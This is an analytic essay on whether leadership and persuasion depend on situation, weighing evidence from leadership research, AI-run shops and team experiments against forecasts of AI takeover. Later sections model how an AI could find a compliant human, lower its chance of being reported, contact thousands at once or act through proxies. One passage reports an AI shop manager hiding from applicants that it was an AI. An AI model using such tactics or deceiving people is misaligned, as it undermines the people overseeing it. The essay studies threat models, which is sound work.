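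The best-known situational theory is Fred Fiedler's contingency model, from the 1960s. Fiedler asked leaders to rate the person they had found hardest to work with. He inferred that leaders who gave harsh ratings cared most about the task, and that those who gave kind ones cared most about relationships. He described each group by how well it got on with its leader, how clearly defined its task was, and how much formal power the leader had. Task-focused leaders did best when these conditions were very good or very bad, and relationship-focused leaders did best in between. If Fiedler was right, we can't say which of two leaders is better without describing the group, just as we couldn't rank the three invented agents whose results depended entirely on their audience. Later tests of his model had mixed results.

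Researchers can test the two views by moving people through several groups and tasks to see whether the same ones keep emerging as leaders. Dean Barnlund did this in 1962 and concluded that leadership depended on the situation. But in 1983 Stephen Zaccaro and David Kenny reanalysed his results and attributed between 49% and 82% of the variation in leadership to stable differences between people. They suggested that the stable quality might be an ability to see what a group needs and adjust to it. If so, both views are partly right, because groups need different things from a leader but some people are good at providing whatever a group needs.

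An AI that has read about every kind of workplace might be unusually adaptable in this sense. But Barnlund's groups were temporary, and nobody in them held an office or had much to lose by following the wrong person.

### Charisma and recognition

Adapting to a group is no use if the group refuses to follow. In *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization*, the sociologist Max Weber (1922) describes charisma as a quality that leads people to treat someone as exceptional, and says that followers' recognition is "decisive for the validity of charisma". A prophet whose believers have all left may be as eloquent as ever but no longer has charismatic authority. An exact copy of a successful prophet would have to win recognition again among people who had never heard of the original.

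Followers can also withdraw recognition because of events that no leader could control. Weber writes that droughts and floods in China counted as signs that an emperor had lost his charisma, and could force him to do public penance or even abdicate. *Charisma disenchanted* (2013) argues that charismatic authority comes more from followers' recognition than from a leader's magnetism. Barisione, in *Reviving Meta-personal charisma in Max Weber*, adds that it depends on public position, timing and what people collectively expect.

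The leader's own qualities still matter, because they help to explain why people follow. Someone who wins recognition from one group after another has a large actor effect, like the speakers whom nearly everyone believes. Weber's definition of charisma doesn't exclude an AI, since it concerns only how followers regard the leader and covers frauds as well as heroes. But Weber thought charisma usually disappears if the leader keeps failing, so anyone who forecasts a charismatic AI needs to explain what it would keep delivering.

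Weber contrasts charisma with legal authority, in which people obey an official because the rules require it, and only within the limits of the office. A tax inspector can demand a firm's accounts but not the owner's car, however charismatic the inspector is. Weber also thought that ruling many people normally requires a staff to carry out orders, and that a staff held together only by money would be unreliable. An AI could avoid that unreliability by using copies of itself as staff, but the copies would still need everyone else to obey them.

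### Leaders who died in office

Measuring how much the holder of an office matters is hard because leaders rarely leave at random. American voters are more likely to re-elect a president during a boom, and coups are rarer when an economy is growing. Jones and Olken (2005), in *Do Leaders Matter?*, avoided this problem by studying national leaders who died of natural causes or in accidents. The timing of such deaths has little to do with the economy, so if growth changes afterwards, the change of leader is a likely cause.

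Jones and Olken found 105 leaders who died in office between 1945 and 2000. They excluded the 28 who were assassinated, because conditions in a country may provoke an assassination, and had suitable growth data for 57 of the others. For each death, they compared average economic growth in the five years before with that in the five years after, leaving out the year of the death. Mozambique's economy, for example, shrank by 7.7% a year under Samora Machel and grew by 2.4% a year after he died. They then checked whether such changes were unusually large for each country.

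Growth changed more after leaders' deaths than chance would explain. Jones and Olken estimate that a leader one standard deviation above average, or better than about 84% of leaders, adds about 1.5 percentage points a year to growth. Growth neither rose nor fell on average after a death, so the shock of losing a leader doesn't explain these changes. Some countries had lost a good leader and others a bad one.

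The effect was 2.1 percentage points in autocracies, but Jones and Olken detected none in democracies. Among autocracies, it was strong in those without political parties, and they found none in those with parties. It was also much stronger without a legislature than with one. The most natural explanation is that parties and legislatures can block or water down what a leader wants, so it matters less who the leader is. Jones and Olken link their results to Weber, who thought that individuals could matter a great deal where neither bureaucracy nor tradition constrained them.

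Another possible explanation is that democracies replace their leaders with similar ones. The method detects only differences between one leader and the next, so it would miss the influence of two powerful presidents with the same policies.

The poorest countries showed no effect either, and Jones and Olken speculate that leaders of weak or failed states have little influence over anything. A leader's personal qualities may therefore matter most in a state that is strong enough to carry out orders but has nobody who can refuse them. A forecaster who imagines an AI in charge of such a state can reasonably expect its abilities to make a large difference. If the state has a working legislature and courts, the forecaster also has to explain how the AI gets past them.

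Even where leaders matter, it is hard to tell which ones are good. Easterly and Pennings (2020), in *Leader Value Added*, estimated the contributions of individual leaders and found that few were statistically significant. The leaders Jones and Olken studied had all reached the top, so their study can't show whether equally able people could have got there.

### The same leaders with people and with AI agents

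The strongest evidence that leaders have a skill they can take from one group to another comes from an experiment with 249 people. In *Measuring Human Leadership Skills with Artificially Intelligent Agents*, Weidmann, Xu and Deming (2025) had each person lead six teams of humans and six teams of AI agents running on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Half the leaders started with humans and half with AI, so practice couldn't favour either kind of team.

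Each team had a leader and three followers and worked on puzzles such as identifying a rare fish. Every member received eight clues, four that the whole team had and four that only that member had, so nobody could solve a puzzle alone. One clue might rule out the Yellowfish because the fish had no yellow spotted scales, while another might describe irrelevant migration habits. Followers could talk only to the leader, who had to draw out the useful clues before time ran out and then say how likely each of five answers was.

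The researchers assigned human followers at random, so a leader whose teams kept doing well probably hadn't just been lucky with followers. Leaders one standard deviation above average solved 53% of the problems, and those one standard deviation below average solved 10%. The leader's identity accounted for half of the variation in the human teams' results, although with only six teams per leader, it would appear to account for about a sixth of the variation by chance alone.

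Weidmann and colleagues found that skill at leading AI agents correlated 0.81 with skill at leading people, after correcting for measurement error (0.67 without the correction). Skill at puzzles, which would help with any followers, explained some of this. But the correlation was still 0.69 after they controlled for typing, reasoning and skill at solving similar puzzles alone, all of which they had tested beforehand.

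Good leaders asked more questions than bad ones, had more back-and-forth with their followers, and said "we" and "us" more often, but they didn't write more words. These habits were associated with success in both kinds of team. Cheerful language was clearly associated with better results only with human followers. The ability to read emotions in faces also seemed to matter slightly more with humans, though the difference could be due to chance.

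A correlation this high is good evidence of an actor effect that persists despite a large change of audience. It is weaker evidence that leadership generally transfers between situations, because the task, the rules and the leader's powers were the same in both tests. The followers also had no reason to hide a clue or want a different leader. Weidmann and colleagues say the next step is to find out whether their test predicts success in real organisations.

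The experiment also left out how people become leaders, because the researchers gave everyone the role. Outside the laboratory, somebody has to appoint the leader, vote for them or agree to follow them. The people who seek the role may not be the best at it. Overconfident participants were keener to lead (a correlation of 0.27 for human teams), while those who judged their own performance accurately contributed more to their teams. A person or an AI with an excellent score might never get a team to lead.

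### AIs that run shops

There is less evidence about AIs leading people, and most of it comes from two small businesses. In April 2026 Andon Labs, an AI safety startup, put an AI agent called Luna in charge of Andon Market, a shop in San Francisco, and one called Mona in charge of a café in Stockholm. Luna runs on a version of Anthropic's Claude and had a budget of $100,000. Mona runs on Google's Gemini and had $21,000.

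Both could organise a good deal. Landymore (2026) reports in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* that Mona set up the café's electricity and internet, advertised for staff and obtained permits for outdoor seating. But it sometimes ordered bread too late, so the baristas had to take sandwiches off the menu. It also ordered 120 eggs for a café without a stove. Willison (2026) recounts in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* that the staff put its strangest purchases on a shelf they called the "Hall of Shame". By mid-May the café had taken $5,700 and spent over $16,000, though some of the spending was on setup.

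Both AIs were lenient with their staff. They approved all 26 requests for leave, according to Huxiu's *好想让AI 来取代我的老板，立刻，马上* (2026). Luna once insisted that an employee go to a friend's graduation, although the employee had offered to work and nobody else could cover the shift. The shop had to close for the day. Luna also let someone work every day for a month, which local law forbids, until humans stepped in.

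In August, Luna became the first AI known to have fired a human employee, who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written an attendance policy and then forgotten it. The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human* reports that Luna recommended the dismissal only after Andon Labs told it to search its memory for the policy and consider whether the employee was a good fit. People at the company reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026) reports that when Andon Labs replayed the situation with other models, the most advanced ones reached the same decision and weaker ones were more hesitant.

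Many of these failures came from poor memory, so better models may well avoid them. But a better memory wouldn't give Luna a manager's legal powers. Luna's instructions have authority because Andon Labs backs them. The company signed the lease, employs the staff and guarantees their pay, and it says it would overrule an illegal or unethical decision.

### Willingness to follow an AI, and the law

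Luna expected people to be reluctant to work for an AI. It didn't always tell applicants that it was an AI unless they asked, and it left this out of its job advertisements because it thought mentioning it would "likely deter good applicants".

The evidence on workers' attitudes is mixed. A third of workers believe an AI boss would make them more productive (Cawley, 2026, *A third of workers believe having an AI boss would make them*), but people can expect to get more done under a boss they would rather not have. *The rise of the bot boss* (Hill, 2026) describes a study that found workers push back when an employer gives software authority over them. Jason Thatcher, one of the researchers, says many human experts are uncomfortable when a bot can approve or reject their work.

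Reluctant workers may still obey an AI, as people obey human managers they dislike. Their obedience then depends on whether the organisation will enforce the AI's decisions and whether they can afford to leave.

The law also limits which offices an AI can hold. Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, requires every company director to be a natural person, and the UK requires at least one to be. An AI therefore can't sit on a Delaware board, but neither rule prevents a director from always voting as an AI recommends. The director remains legally responsible and can change their mind, which gives the company a check that it would lose if the AI held the seat.

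### A safety lead among identical agents

Giving an AI a role can also change its own behaviour. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single AI agents with teams in which one agent managed eight programmers. Every agent in a team ran on the same Claude model. One task was to build a program that decided which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, which the instructions described as fatal if missed. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient. No program could do both, so the agents had to choose which goal to favour.

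Teams put safety first less often than single agents did. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the team's programs caught 59 percentage points fewer sepsis cases than the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and between 1 and 5 points for the last two. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program on real data. They were also less likely to fix a danger they found, because it fell outside the part they were working on. Srinivasan and colleagues call this diffusion of responsibility, after the finding in psychology that bystanders are less likely to help when others are present.

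The researchers then had the manager name one of the eight programmers as safety lead, who was responsible for the whole system and allowed to change any part of it. Averaged over the five models, these teams' programs caught 26 percentage points more cases than ordinary teams' programs, enough to match a single agent. About three quarters of this gain disappeared when the researchers controlled for whether anyone had tested the program, found the danger and tried to fix it. Two of the models benefited less. Naming a safety lead and having the manager write down the safety requirements for everyone was the most reliable remedy, and it raised the gain to 32 points.

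This comes close to a duplicate test, because the safety lead was the same model as the other programmers and had the same tools. The researchers tried telling all eight programmers that they were personally responsible for safety and should fix any problem they saw, but the results still fell short of those with a safety lead. So the improvement seems to have come from giving one agent the job, and not just from mentioning safety or allowing repairs.

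In a second task, building a program that recommended news articles, the gap was smaller and diffusion of responsibility explained it less well. It is also unclear how much the safety lead led the other agents, since it could fix the program on its own. And the other agents had no ambitions or grudges, which might make people resent a colleague's promotion.

These results suggest that identical agents can each leave a job to the others. Forecasts in which thousands of copies of an AI work together towards a takeover often assume instead that the copies will coordinate well because they are identical. But the results also suggest that the copies could easily fix this problem by putting one copy in charge.

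### Coordinating, being accepted and holding office

Suppose a flood cuts off a town. A retired engineer with a radio and a map tells each group of volunteers where to go, though few of them know who is speaking. Frightened residents gather around a priest they have known for years and do what the priest asks. The mayor is unpopular, but only the mayor can order an evacuation or spend the town's money. The engineer coordinates the rescue, the residents accept the priest as their leader, and the mayor holds the office.

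An exact copy of the engineer could do the same job in the next town with another radio and map. A copy of the priest would be a stranger there, and a copy of the mayor would have no power to order an evacuation.

Weidmann and colleagues measured something like the engineer's skill, and future AIs may have a great deal of it. Luna has some of the mayor's powers, lent by Andon Labs, and uses them rather badly. Neither these experiments nor the two shops show people choosing to follow an AI that nobody had put in charge, the way the residents follow the priest.

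An agent that has only one of these advantages can sometimes borrow the others. If the engineer tells the mayor which streets to evacuate, and the mayor signs every order, the engineer is running the town without holding office. The AI advisers in *AI 2027* gain much of their influence this way. The mayor can end the arrangement by refusing to sign, but may find that hard if nobody else in the town knows how to run the rescue.

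## What more ability achieves when the situation stays the same

The engineer in the flooded town could become far better at directing volunteers and still have no power to order an evacuation. But better advice from the engineer might make the mayor more likely to sign each order. People who disagree about takeover forecasts often disagree about whether the obstacles an AI would face make success harder or impossible.

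In chess, skill can make up for some disadvantages but not others. The best chess programs can start without a knight and still beat strong human players. A player with only a king left can't checkmate anyone, however skilled they are.

### Difficulty and ceilings

Item response theory, which psychologists use to design and score tests, has a formula with a separate number for each kind of obstacle:

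> chance of success = *d* / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

Here e is about 2.718, and *d* is the ceiling. Ability and difficulty are on the same scale, and when they are equal, the agent's success rate is half the ceiling. Test designers set *d* below 1 for questions that even the best students sometimes get wrong by accident. The chess-style ratings that researchers gave to models playing Among Us follow the same curve, but with *d* fixed at 1.

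Suppose a task has a difficulty of 3 and an AI's ability rises from 2 to 6. If *d* is 1, its chance of success rises from 27% to 95%. If *d* is 0.10, it rises from 2.7% to 9.5%. The AI becomes about three and a half times as likely to succeed in both cases, but it usually succeeds only in the first. Raising its ability to 10 would raise that chance to 99.9% in the first case and 10% in the second.

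A ceiling of 10% can mean that in nine cases out of ten, nothing the agent could do would work. The table gives examples of obstacles an AI might face when it needs something from a guard or an official.

| Obstacle | Effect |
|---|---|
| The guard distrusts strangers | Harder, but a better story may work |
| The guard has no key | A ceiling of zero for any plan that relies on this guard to open the door |
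| Half of all officials delete messages from AIs unread | A ceiling of 50% for a message to an official chosen at random |
| The official would lose their job by agreeing | Harder if some argument or offer could outweigh the job, and a ceiling if none could |

Much of the disagreement is about cases like the last one. In the AI-box games, some gatekeepers gave in even though they had every right to refuse, which suggests that a person's resolve often makes persuasion harder but not impossible. An institution can do better by taking away the person's power to agree. Banks, for example, use safes with time locks that staff can't open early, so a robber gains nothing by persuading them. Training the staff to be brave would only make the robbery harder.

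The difference also affects how much a second safeguard helps. Suppose two officials must both approve a request and decide independently, and an AI with an ability of 6 faces a difficulty of 3 with each. Without ceilings, the AI gets both approvals 91% of the time, so the second official adds little protection. If each official has a ceiling of 50%, it gets both only 23% of the time, and unlimited ability would raise this only to 25%.

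### Why weak agents can't settle the question

Suppose a company adds a safeguard, and the success rate of a model with an ability of 2 falls from 27% to 2.7%. The safeguard may have imposed a ceiling of 10%, or it may have raised the difficulty from 3 to about 5.6. These explanations predict nearly the same success rates for weak models but very different ones for strong models.

| Ability | If the task is harder | If there is a 10% ceiling |
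|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.4% | 0.5% |
| 2 | 2.7% | 2.7% |
| 4 | 17% | 7% |
| 6 | 60% | 9.5% |
| 8 | 92% | 9.9% |

When ability is far below difficulty, the 1 in the formula hardly matters, and the chance of success is close to *d* × e^(ability − difficulty). Cutting *d* to a tenth then has almost the same effect as adding 2.3 to the difficulty, because e^2.3 is about 10. In 1,000 attempts, a model with an ability of 0 would succeed about four times if the task were harder and about five times if it had a ceiling, and luck could easily produce that difference. The failures of a weak AI therefore fit both the sceptic's explanation and the believer's, and give little reason to prefer either.

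A model with an ability of 4 would succeed about 168 times in 1,000 attempts in one case and 73 in the other. Testing several generations of models on the same task can therefore answer the question eventually, but perhaps not until some models are strong enough to be dangerous.

Evaluators could estimate roughly how high the success rate can go earlier by testing a human who has every advantage. If managers ask their own guards to open a door and only one guard in ten agrees, the highest success rate a stranger could reach is probably not much above 10%. It could be higher if the stranger could try something the managers couldn't, such as a bribe.

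### Chollet and Yudkowsky

The best-known argument for ceilings on AI is François Chollet's 2017 essay "The impossibility of intelligence explosion". Chollet argued that "intelligence is situational" because a brain is only one part of a system that includes a body, other people and a culture. A gifted person born 10,000 years ago would never have learned to read. Chollet thought an AI with a superhuman brain in a human body today would probably achieve no more than a clever person does. Otherwise, he argued, people with exceptionally high IQs would already have unusual control over their circumstances, and they don't.

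Eliezer Yudkowsky, who played the AI-box games, replied in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which he co-founded.

Chollet had cited the "no free lunch" theorem, which says that no method of solving problems beats chance across all possible problems. Yudkowsky answered that the real world has patterns, and some methods can learn many kinds of pattern. His example is predicting a biased coin. A rule that always gives heads a 73% chance is perfect for a coin that lands heads 73% of the time and terrible for one that does so 7% of the time. Laplace's rule of succession learns from the coin instead. After *M* heads and *N* tails, it gives heads this probability:

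> (*M* + 1) / (*M* + *N* + 2)

A learner that starts by giving a coin a 50% chance of heads raises its estimate to 67% after 150 heads and 75 tails. Within a couple of hundred flips, it does about as well as a rule specialised for that coin, and it can learn a second coin too. Humans can learn many more patterns than this, which is why they can function on the Moon although evolution never prepared them for it.

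This is a good answer to the claim that ability belongs to one environment. But accuracy in predicting the coins also has a ceiling. Someone who knows only the earlier flips can't expect to call more than half of a fair coin's flips correctly, or more than 73% of the biased coin's. A better learner reaches the ceiling sooner and with more kinds of coin, but exceeding it requires different information, such as a view of the coin as it leaves the hand.

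Yudkowsky also rejected the evidence from people with high IQs. He argued that all humans have much the same kind of brain, so the differences between them don't show what a very different mind could do. Chollet's reasoning would also imply that humans can't build rockets, since the smartest chimpanzees don't.

The formula shows that a narrow range of abilities can hide how much ability matters. If every human had an ability between 1.8 and 2.2, their success rates at a task with a difficulty of 3 and no ceiling would range only from 23% to 31%. An ability of 6 would bring success 95% of the time, but an observer who saw only humans might conclude that ability hardly mattered. If the task instead had a difficulty of 1.85 and a ceiling of 50%, the same people would succeed 24% to 29% of the time. It would be hard to tell these two cases apart by studying humans alone.

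Yudkowsky's favourite counterexample to Chollet's argument is AlphaGo Zero, a program that taught itself the board game Go in three days and surpassed everything humans had learned about it. It could learn by playing against itself because the rules of Go determine who has won. It didn't need the teachers and records of old games that human players need, although Chollet's argument might suggest that any player would. An AI can't practise on a particular minister in the same way, but it could rehearse with a simulation and hope that the minister behaves similarly.

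Chollet believed that civilisation as a whole, not any individual, would create superhuman AI. MIRI's reply mentions a game in which the chess champion Garry Kasparov beat thousands of people who discussed their moves online with help from four chess masters. The game shows that many minds don't simply add up to a better one. It is less useful for judging a struggle over power, because the rules guaranteed Kasparov every second move, whatever his opponents did.

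Newer evidence counts against Chollet's claim that human brains "were never a significant bottleneck" in designing AI. *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), describes an assessment by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI, after three months inside Anthropic. METR concluded that Anthropic was making progress on well-defined tasks twice as fast as a year earlier, and that Anthropic's use of AI in research probably caused most of the speedup. If adding artificial thinking speeds up the work this much, a shortage of thinking must have been holding it back.

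Yudkowsky doesn't deny that limits exist, but he calls it a fallacy to treat something as harmless because it is bounded. His example is a supernova, which is dangerous even though its heat is finite. A limit is reassuring only if it is low compared with the stakes. A bank might accept a 10% chance that a caller talks a clerk into a $50 refund, but a government couldn't accept a 10% chance of losing control of its army to an AI, even if the AI could try only once.

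### Capability and power

Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) write in *The Problem*, an introduction to MIRI's views, that there is no ceiling at human-level capabilities. They note that within a year AI went from never winning a Go match against the weakest human professionals to never losing one against the best. Their claim is about how able AI can become. That is a separate question from how often ability succeeds, because an AI could keep improving forever and still fail to open a time lock early.

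Narayanan and Kapoor combine the two views. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they accept that AI capabilities will probably increase indefinitely, but they distinguish capability from power, which they define as the ability to modify one's environment. They describe a danger in which growing capability gives AI systems more power, and growing power leads to a loss of human control. They would rather stop capable AI from becoming powerful. They think people who worry about superintelligence are too pessimistic about doing this, and so concentrate on making powerful AI share human aims.

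Some of the suggested measures set ceilings, while others mainly add difficulty. Giving an AI only the access it needs for its task prevents it from doing anything that requires other access, unless it can get that access another way. An audit makes misconduct harder to hide, but a more able AI may be better at passing audits. The newsletter AI as Normal Technology says that many limits on AI's power are, and should be, external to the systems. The word "should" matters because a company can remove an external limit whenever it becomes inconvenient.

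Narayanan and Kapoor also argue from history that human power must come from knowledge and technology, since modern humans can alter the planet's climate but differ little in biology from their distant ancestors. This shows that power can grow enormously while brains stay the same, but better brains might still add power, because the comparison doesn't include any. Intelligence also helped to produce the technology.

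They also claim that AI isn't more intelligent, in any useful sense, than people acting with the help of AI. That may be true when the AI is helping. But in most takeover forecasts, the AI is secretly working against the people who rely on it, so they can't count its ability as part of their own.

AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* agrees with the essay that some error in forecasting and persuasion is unavoidable, but sees no reason why the limit should fall at the human level. Someone who had seen only their native village wouldn't have predicted that anyone could be as persuasive as Steve Jobs or Ronald Reagan. In 1980, an observer might have thought that professional pundits were as good as forecasters could be. Researchers then found "superforecasters" who did better, and later improved on their results by combining many people's predictions. Evolution in the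 African savanna also didn't reward people for making the most accurate forecasts possible.

These examples show that the best performance so far is poor evidence of a ceiling, but they don't show how much room is left. The AI Futures Project concedes that there may not be much in forecasting. The 2026 experiments in which AI outdid champion debaters support its position on persuasion, at least when the listener loses nothing by agreeing. But those results don't rule out a ceiling somewhat above the best humans. The most that anyone could shift opinion in one text chat might still be 15 percentage points or 50.

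In its reply on access to power, the AI Futures Project argues that the boldest users determine how fast AI spreads, not the most cautious. It cites a survey in which 51% of government employees used AI daily or several times a week. The survey is good evidence that officials will consult AI, but not that they will let it make decisions. The AI Futures Project also says that laboratories with superintelligence could use it to overcome other obstacles, for instance by influencing bureaucracies to cut red tape. This assumes an answer to the disputed question of whether influencing those bureaucracies would only be hard or would sometimes be impossible.

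The argument continues. In October 2026, Narayanan was the guest on The Ezra Klein Show's *Intelligence Isn’t Power* (2026).

### Patel's two essays

In May 2026, Patel made a related case in *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*. Patel wrote that if intelligence means the ability to achieve goals in many domains, then Stalin was the most intelligent person who ever lived. If it means skill with abstract ideas, the most powerful people aren't the most intelligent, because "the physicists are not running the world". Patel argued that Donald Trump is powerful because the US government gives him authority and hundreds of millions of people consider that government legitimate.

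Patel expected automated firms to outcompete everyone else in ordinary capitalist ways, rather than one AI to outthink the world. The essay cites the economist Garett Jones, who found that a person's IQ is only modestly related to their income, while a nation's average IQ is strongly related to how well it does. Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine, died in poverty, but Britain became powerful partly because it had many people like him.

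Readers raised two good objections. One was that intelligence can be necessary for power without being sufficient, and the reader asked whether somebody with an IQ of 70 could become president. The other was that thousands of copies of an AI could act as a group. The contrast between people and nations may then count against Patel's reassurance, because the cooperating copies would resemble a nation more than a lone inventor. But they would have to cooperate well, which the teams of Claude agents without a safety lead often failed to do.

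By November, Patel had changed his mind about how fast AI would improve, and expected it to match the best human experts in every field by 2030. This weakens the May essay's argument that developers were training AI for tasks such as coding, where skill isn't closely related to power. An AI as good as the best diplomats and campaign managers would have skills much more relevant to power.

The claim that power comes from authority and trust still holds. AI's ability to do AI research is a reason to expect faster progress in what the systems can do, but it doesn't determine who will obey them. Many people with the skills to run a country never get to run one, and an AI with those skills would still need someone to give it the position. It might need this less if it could invent weapons or build its own industry, because it could then act without anyone's trust.

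Paul Christiano, who helped develop the standard method of training AI from human feedback, is more worried about such abilities. He told Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, that if nothing slows progress, there is a one-in-three chance of superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year. He thinks even a system trained entirely inside a data centre could leave humans with very little chance of competing with or controlling it. This is nearly the opposite of Chollet's view that intelligence has to develop together with its environment.

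### Politicians who succeed only once

Some sceptics argue that fields differ in how much skill can achieve. In noughts and crosses, two careful players always draw, so extra skill gives no advantage. Chess and mathematics reward skill far more, and a few people dominate everyone else. The sceptics think politics is closer to noughts and crosses because it is noisy and opponents adapt. They point out that famous politicians rose to power only once or twice, and hardly ever in several different political systems, so they may just have been the right person at the right time.

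The French diplomat Talleyrand is a partial counterexample. He served as foreign minister under the revolutionary Directory, Napoleon and the restored monarchy. But he kept his connections and his knowledge of France throughout, so he wasn't quite starting again among strangers.

We should expect a lack of repeat winners even if political talent matters a great deal. Suppose an ordinary ambitious person has a 1 in 10,000 chance of leading their country and a very talented one has a 1 in 100 chance. Of 1,000 very talented people, about ten would reach the top. If all ten could then start again in another country, there would be only about a 10% chance that any of them would succeed again. Talent multiplies the odds by 100 in this example, yet historians would probably find no repeat winners and might attribute every career to luck.

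The example doesn't show that an AI could do better than 1 in 100. That figure might be low because leading a country is very difficult, in which case a more capable candidate would do better. It might also be low because there is only one post and other people had already decided who would get it. Politicians have all had roughly human abilities, so we can't learn from their careers which explanation is right.

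### How much words can do

Claims about how persuasive AI could be vary widely. An AI might sell things as well as a good car salesman, or inspire people as much as history's most charismatic leaders did. It might do this to millions of people at once, with a different message for each. Stronger claims are that it could produce something like hypnosis, so that people act against their own character, or even control anyone's movements through text or sound.

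The economist Bryan Caplan is confident that no intelligence could find ten words that would make him kill himself, because words don't work that way. He is very probably right, but his example allows the speaker only ten words and demands the greatest possible sacrifice from the listener. Even if no intelligence could persuade him in that situation, it doesn't follow that greater intelligence would add little for an adviser who talks to an official every day for a year and asks only for a signature.

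The strongest argument for something like mind control is that if a person can perform an action, some state of their brain would lead to it. Researchers can already construct strange inputs that make an AI model produce an output they have chosen. But they usually have access to the model's parameters or can make many attempts, and nobody has that kind of access to a living brain. An AI that could only talk to someone might never learn enough to find the right input, if one exists. More intelligence would help it use what it learned, but couldn't give it information that the conversation didn't contain.

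Hypnosis between people is a weaker precedent than it seems, because it generally requires a willing subject. Car salesmen have the same advantage with a customer who walks in wanting a car. Success with willing people doesn't show that persuading unwilling ones is only a little harder, and for some of them it may be impossible.

### Why mathematical proof is a poor guide

AI has exceeded expected limits the most in mathematics. Patel recalls that models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers in 2023 but won a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025. In 2026, AI took 88 hours to solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven problems that each carry a $1 million prize. In 2024, Patel asked Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, why models that knew so much weren't connecting ideas from different fields to make discoveries. Models have since made hundreds of important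 discoveries this way.

Success in politics or negotiation depends on other people's consent, but proving a theorem doesn't. Whoever finds a proof has succeeded, and a program that checks proofs will accept it from anyone. An exact copy of the AI could prove the same theorem in any surroundings. A minister, however, can reject a flawless argument because voters would object, because the cabinet has to agree, or because the minister dislikes taking advice from a machine. If a theorem has a proof, enough ability could raise the chance of finding it to 100%, however difficult it is, but nobody can say in advance that the same is true of persuading a minister.

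Proof is also unusually easy to practise. *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) argues that AI is strongest where a computer can measure progress, and that a model that solves Millennium Prize problems still can't do a video editor's job. Success in mathematics therefore gives too optimistic a picture of social tasks, where ability may grow more slowly and the same ability may achieve less.

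AI's progress is uneven even within mathematics. Patel quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who sees very little evidence that current AI can "ask powerful questions or find profound new fields of mathematical enquiry". Patel answers that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without being able to do either. Both points are fair. A new field also needs other mathematicians to take it up, so founding one depends on people's agreement in a way that proof doesn't.

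The persuasion experiments are a better guide to tasks that need consent, because listeners were free to disagree. AI persuaded about half of those who initially opposed its side. A stronger AI might persuade most of the rest or hardly any, and we can't tell which from results at one level of ability. Researchers could find out by repeating the experiment with each new generation of models, using the same issues and similar listeners. If the share persuaded rose to 60% and then 75%, that would show that many of the remaining listeners were harder to persuade but still persuadable. If it stayed near 50% while the models improved at other tasks, that would be good evidence of a ceiling.

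## When an agent can choose or change its situation

A ceiling on social success applies to one situation. If a guard has no key, nobody can talk the guard into opening the door, but an AI could look for another guard or get a job that comes with a key. Many people who expect an AI takeover would therefore accept that social success depends on the situation, but argue that a capable AI can choose a better one.

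### Searching for someone who will agree

Suppose one person in 1,000 would do what an AI asks, and the AI can't tell who. If it asks *n* people who decide independently, the chance that at least one agrees is

> 1 − (1 − 0.001)^*n*

Suppose an AI needs one person to agree to a request, and each person it asks has an independent one-in-1,000 chance of agreeing. If it can ask 10,000 people, the chance that at least one agrees is 99.995%. The AI hardly needs to be persuasive, because even if each person's chance were only one in 10,000, it would still find someone 63% of the time. But if only five people have the authority it needs, its chance is 0.5%. Persuasiveness matters much more with this small group, because raising each person's chance of agreeing to one in ten would raise the AI's chance of success to 41%.

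Searching can therefore replace skill when many people could each provide what the AI needs. Millions of people could open a bank account for it or rent it a server, but very few can change the rules on what a laboratory's models may access. The attempts must also succeed or fail independently. If there is a 30% chance that a spam filter blocks every message, the AI's chance of success can't exceed 70%, however many people it writes to.

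### The cost of getting caught

Asking 10,000 people also gives 10,000 people the chance to report the AI. Suppose each attempt has a probability *s* of success and a probability *q* of ending the campaign, because someone raises the alarm and the developer shuts the AI down. Otherwise, the AI moves on to the next person. The chance that success comes first is

> *s* / (*s* + *q*)

If *s* is 0.1% and *q* is 1%, this is only about 9%. The campaign lasts 91 attempts on average, so the AI's ability to reach thousands more people makes almost no difference.

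The AI would succeed half the time if it became ten times as persuasive, or if people became ten times less likely to expose it. It can reduce the risk of exposure, for example by first asking for something harmless and continuing only with people who respond well. But the risk also depends on the people it approaches. If ten employees get odd requests and each tells only their own manager, perhaps nobody will notice a pattern, whereas a security team that receives all the reports might notice it by the third.

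An AI could avoid this problem by contacting all 10,000 people at once, before anyone can react. It would almost certainly find a helper, and someone would almost certainly report it. This works if the AI needs something the helper can provide within minutes, such as a password, but not if it needs something that takes months, such as a change in the law.

### Ways to gain a position

The AI could also try to gain money, helpers or an official role. Bales's *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* uses "power" roughly for things like these, which help many different agents pursue many different goals. To gain any of them, the AI needs some ability of its own and some cooperation from other people.

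An AI could earn money by writing software or trading shares, neither of which takes much social skill. But it would need a bank to open an account in the name of a human or a company, because an AI isn't a legal person. The money may also buy more work than it would today. Rose Hadshar, a researcher at Forethought, told the interviewer Zershaaneh Qureshi that even billionaires find it hard to turn money into work, because people have particular skills, refuse some jobs and are hard to organise in large numbers. AI workers would have none of these limits, and their owner could make more of them by buying more computing power. That would make a rich AI more powerful than a rich person is today, but rich people and companies could buy the same workers.

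An AI could also act through human proxies. *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* proposes that it choose several ambitious people, help all of them, and give more help to those who get ahead. The essay cites dictators such as Lenin and Hitler as evidence that one person can take over a state. A friend of the author objected that power is something like an efficient market, in which people notice strange new tactics and push back. But according to the essay, this market has often failed during crises, and an AI could wait years for one, as Lenin did.

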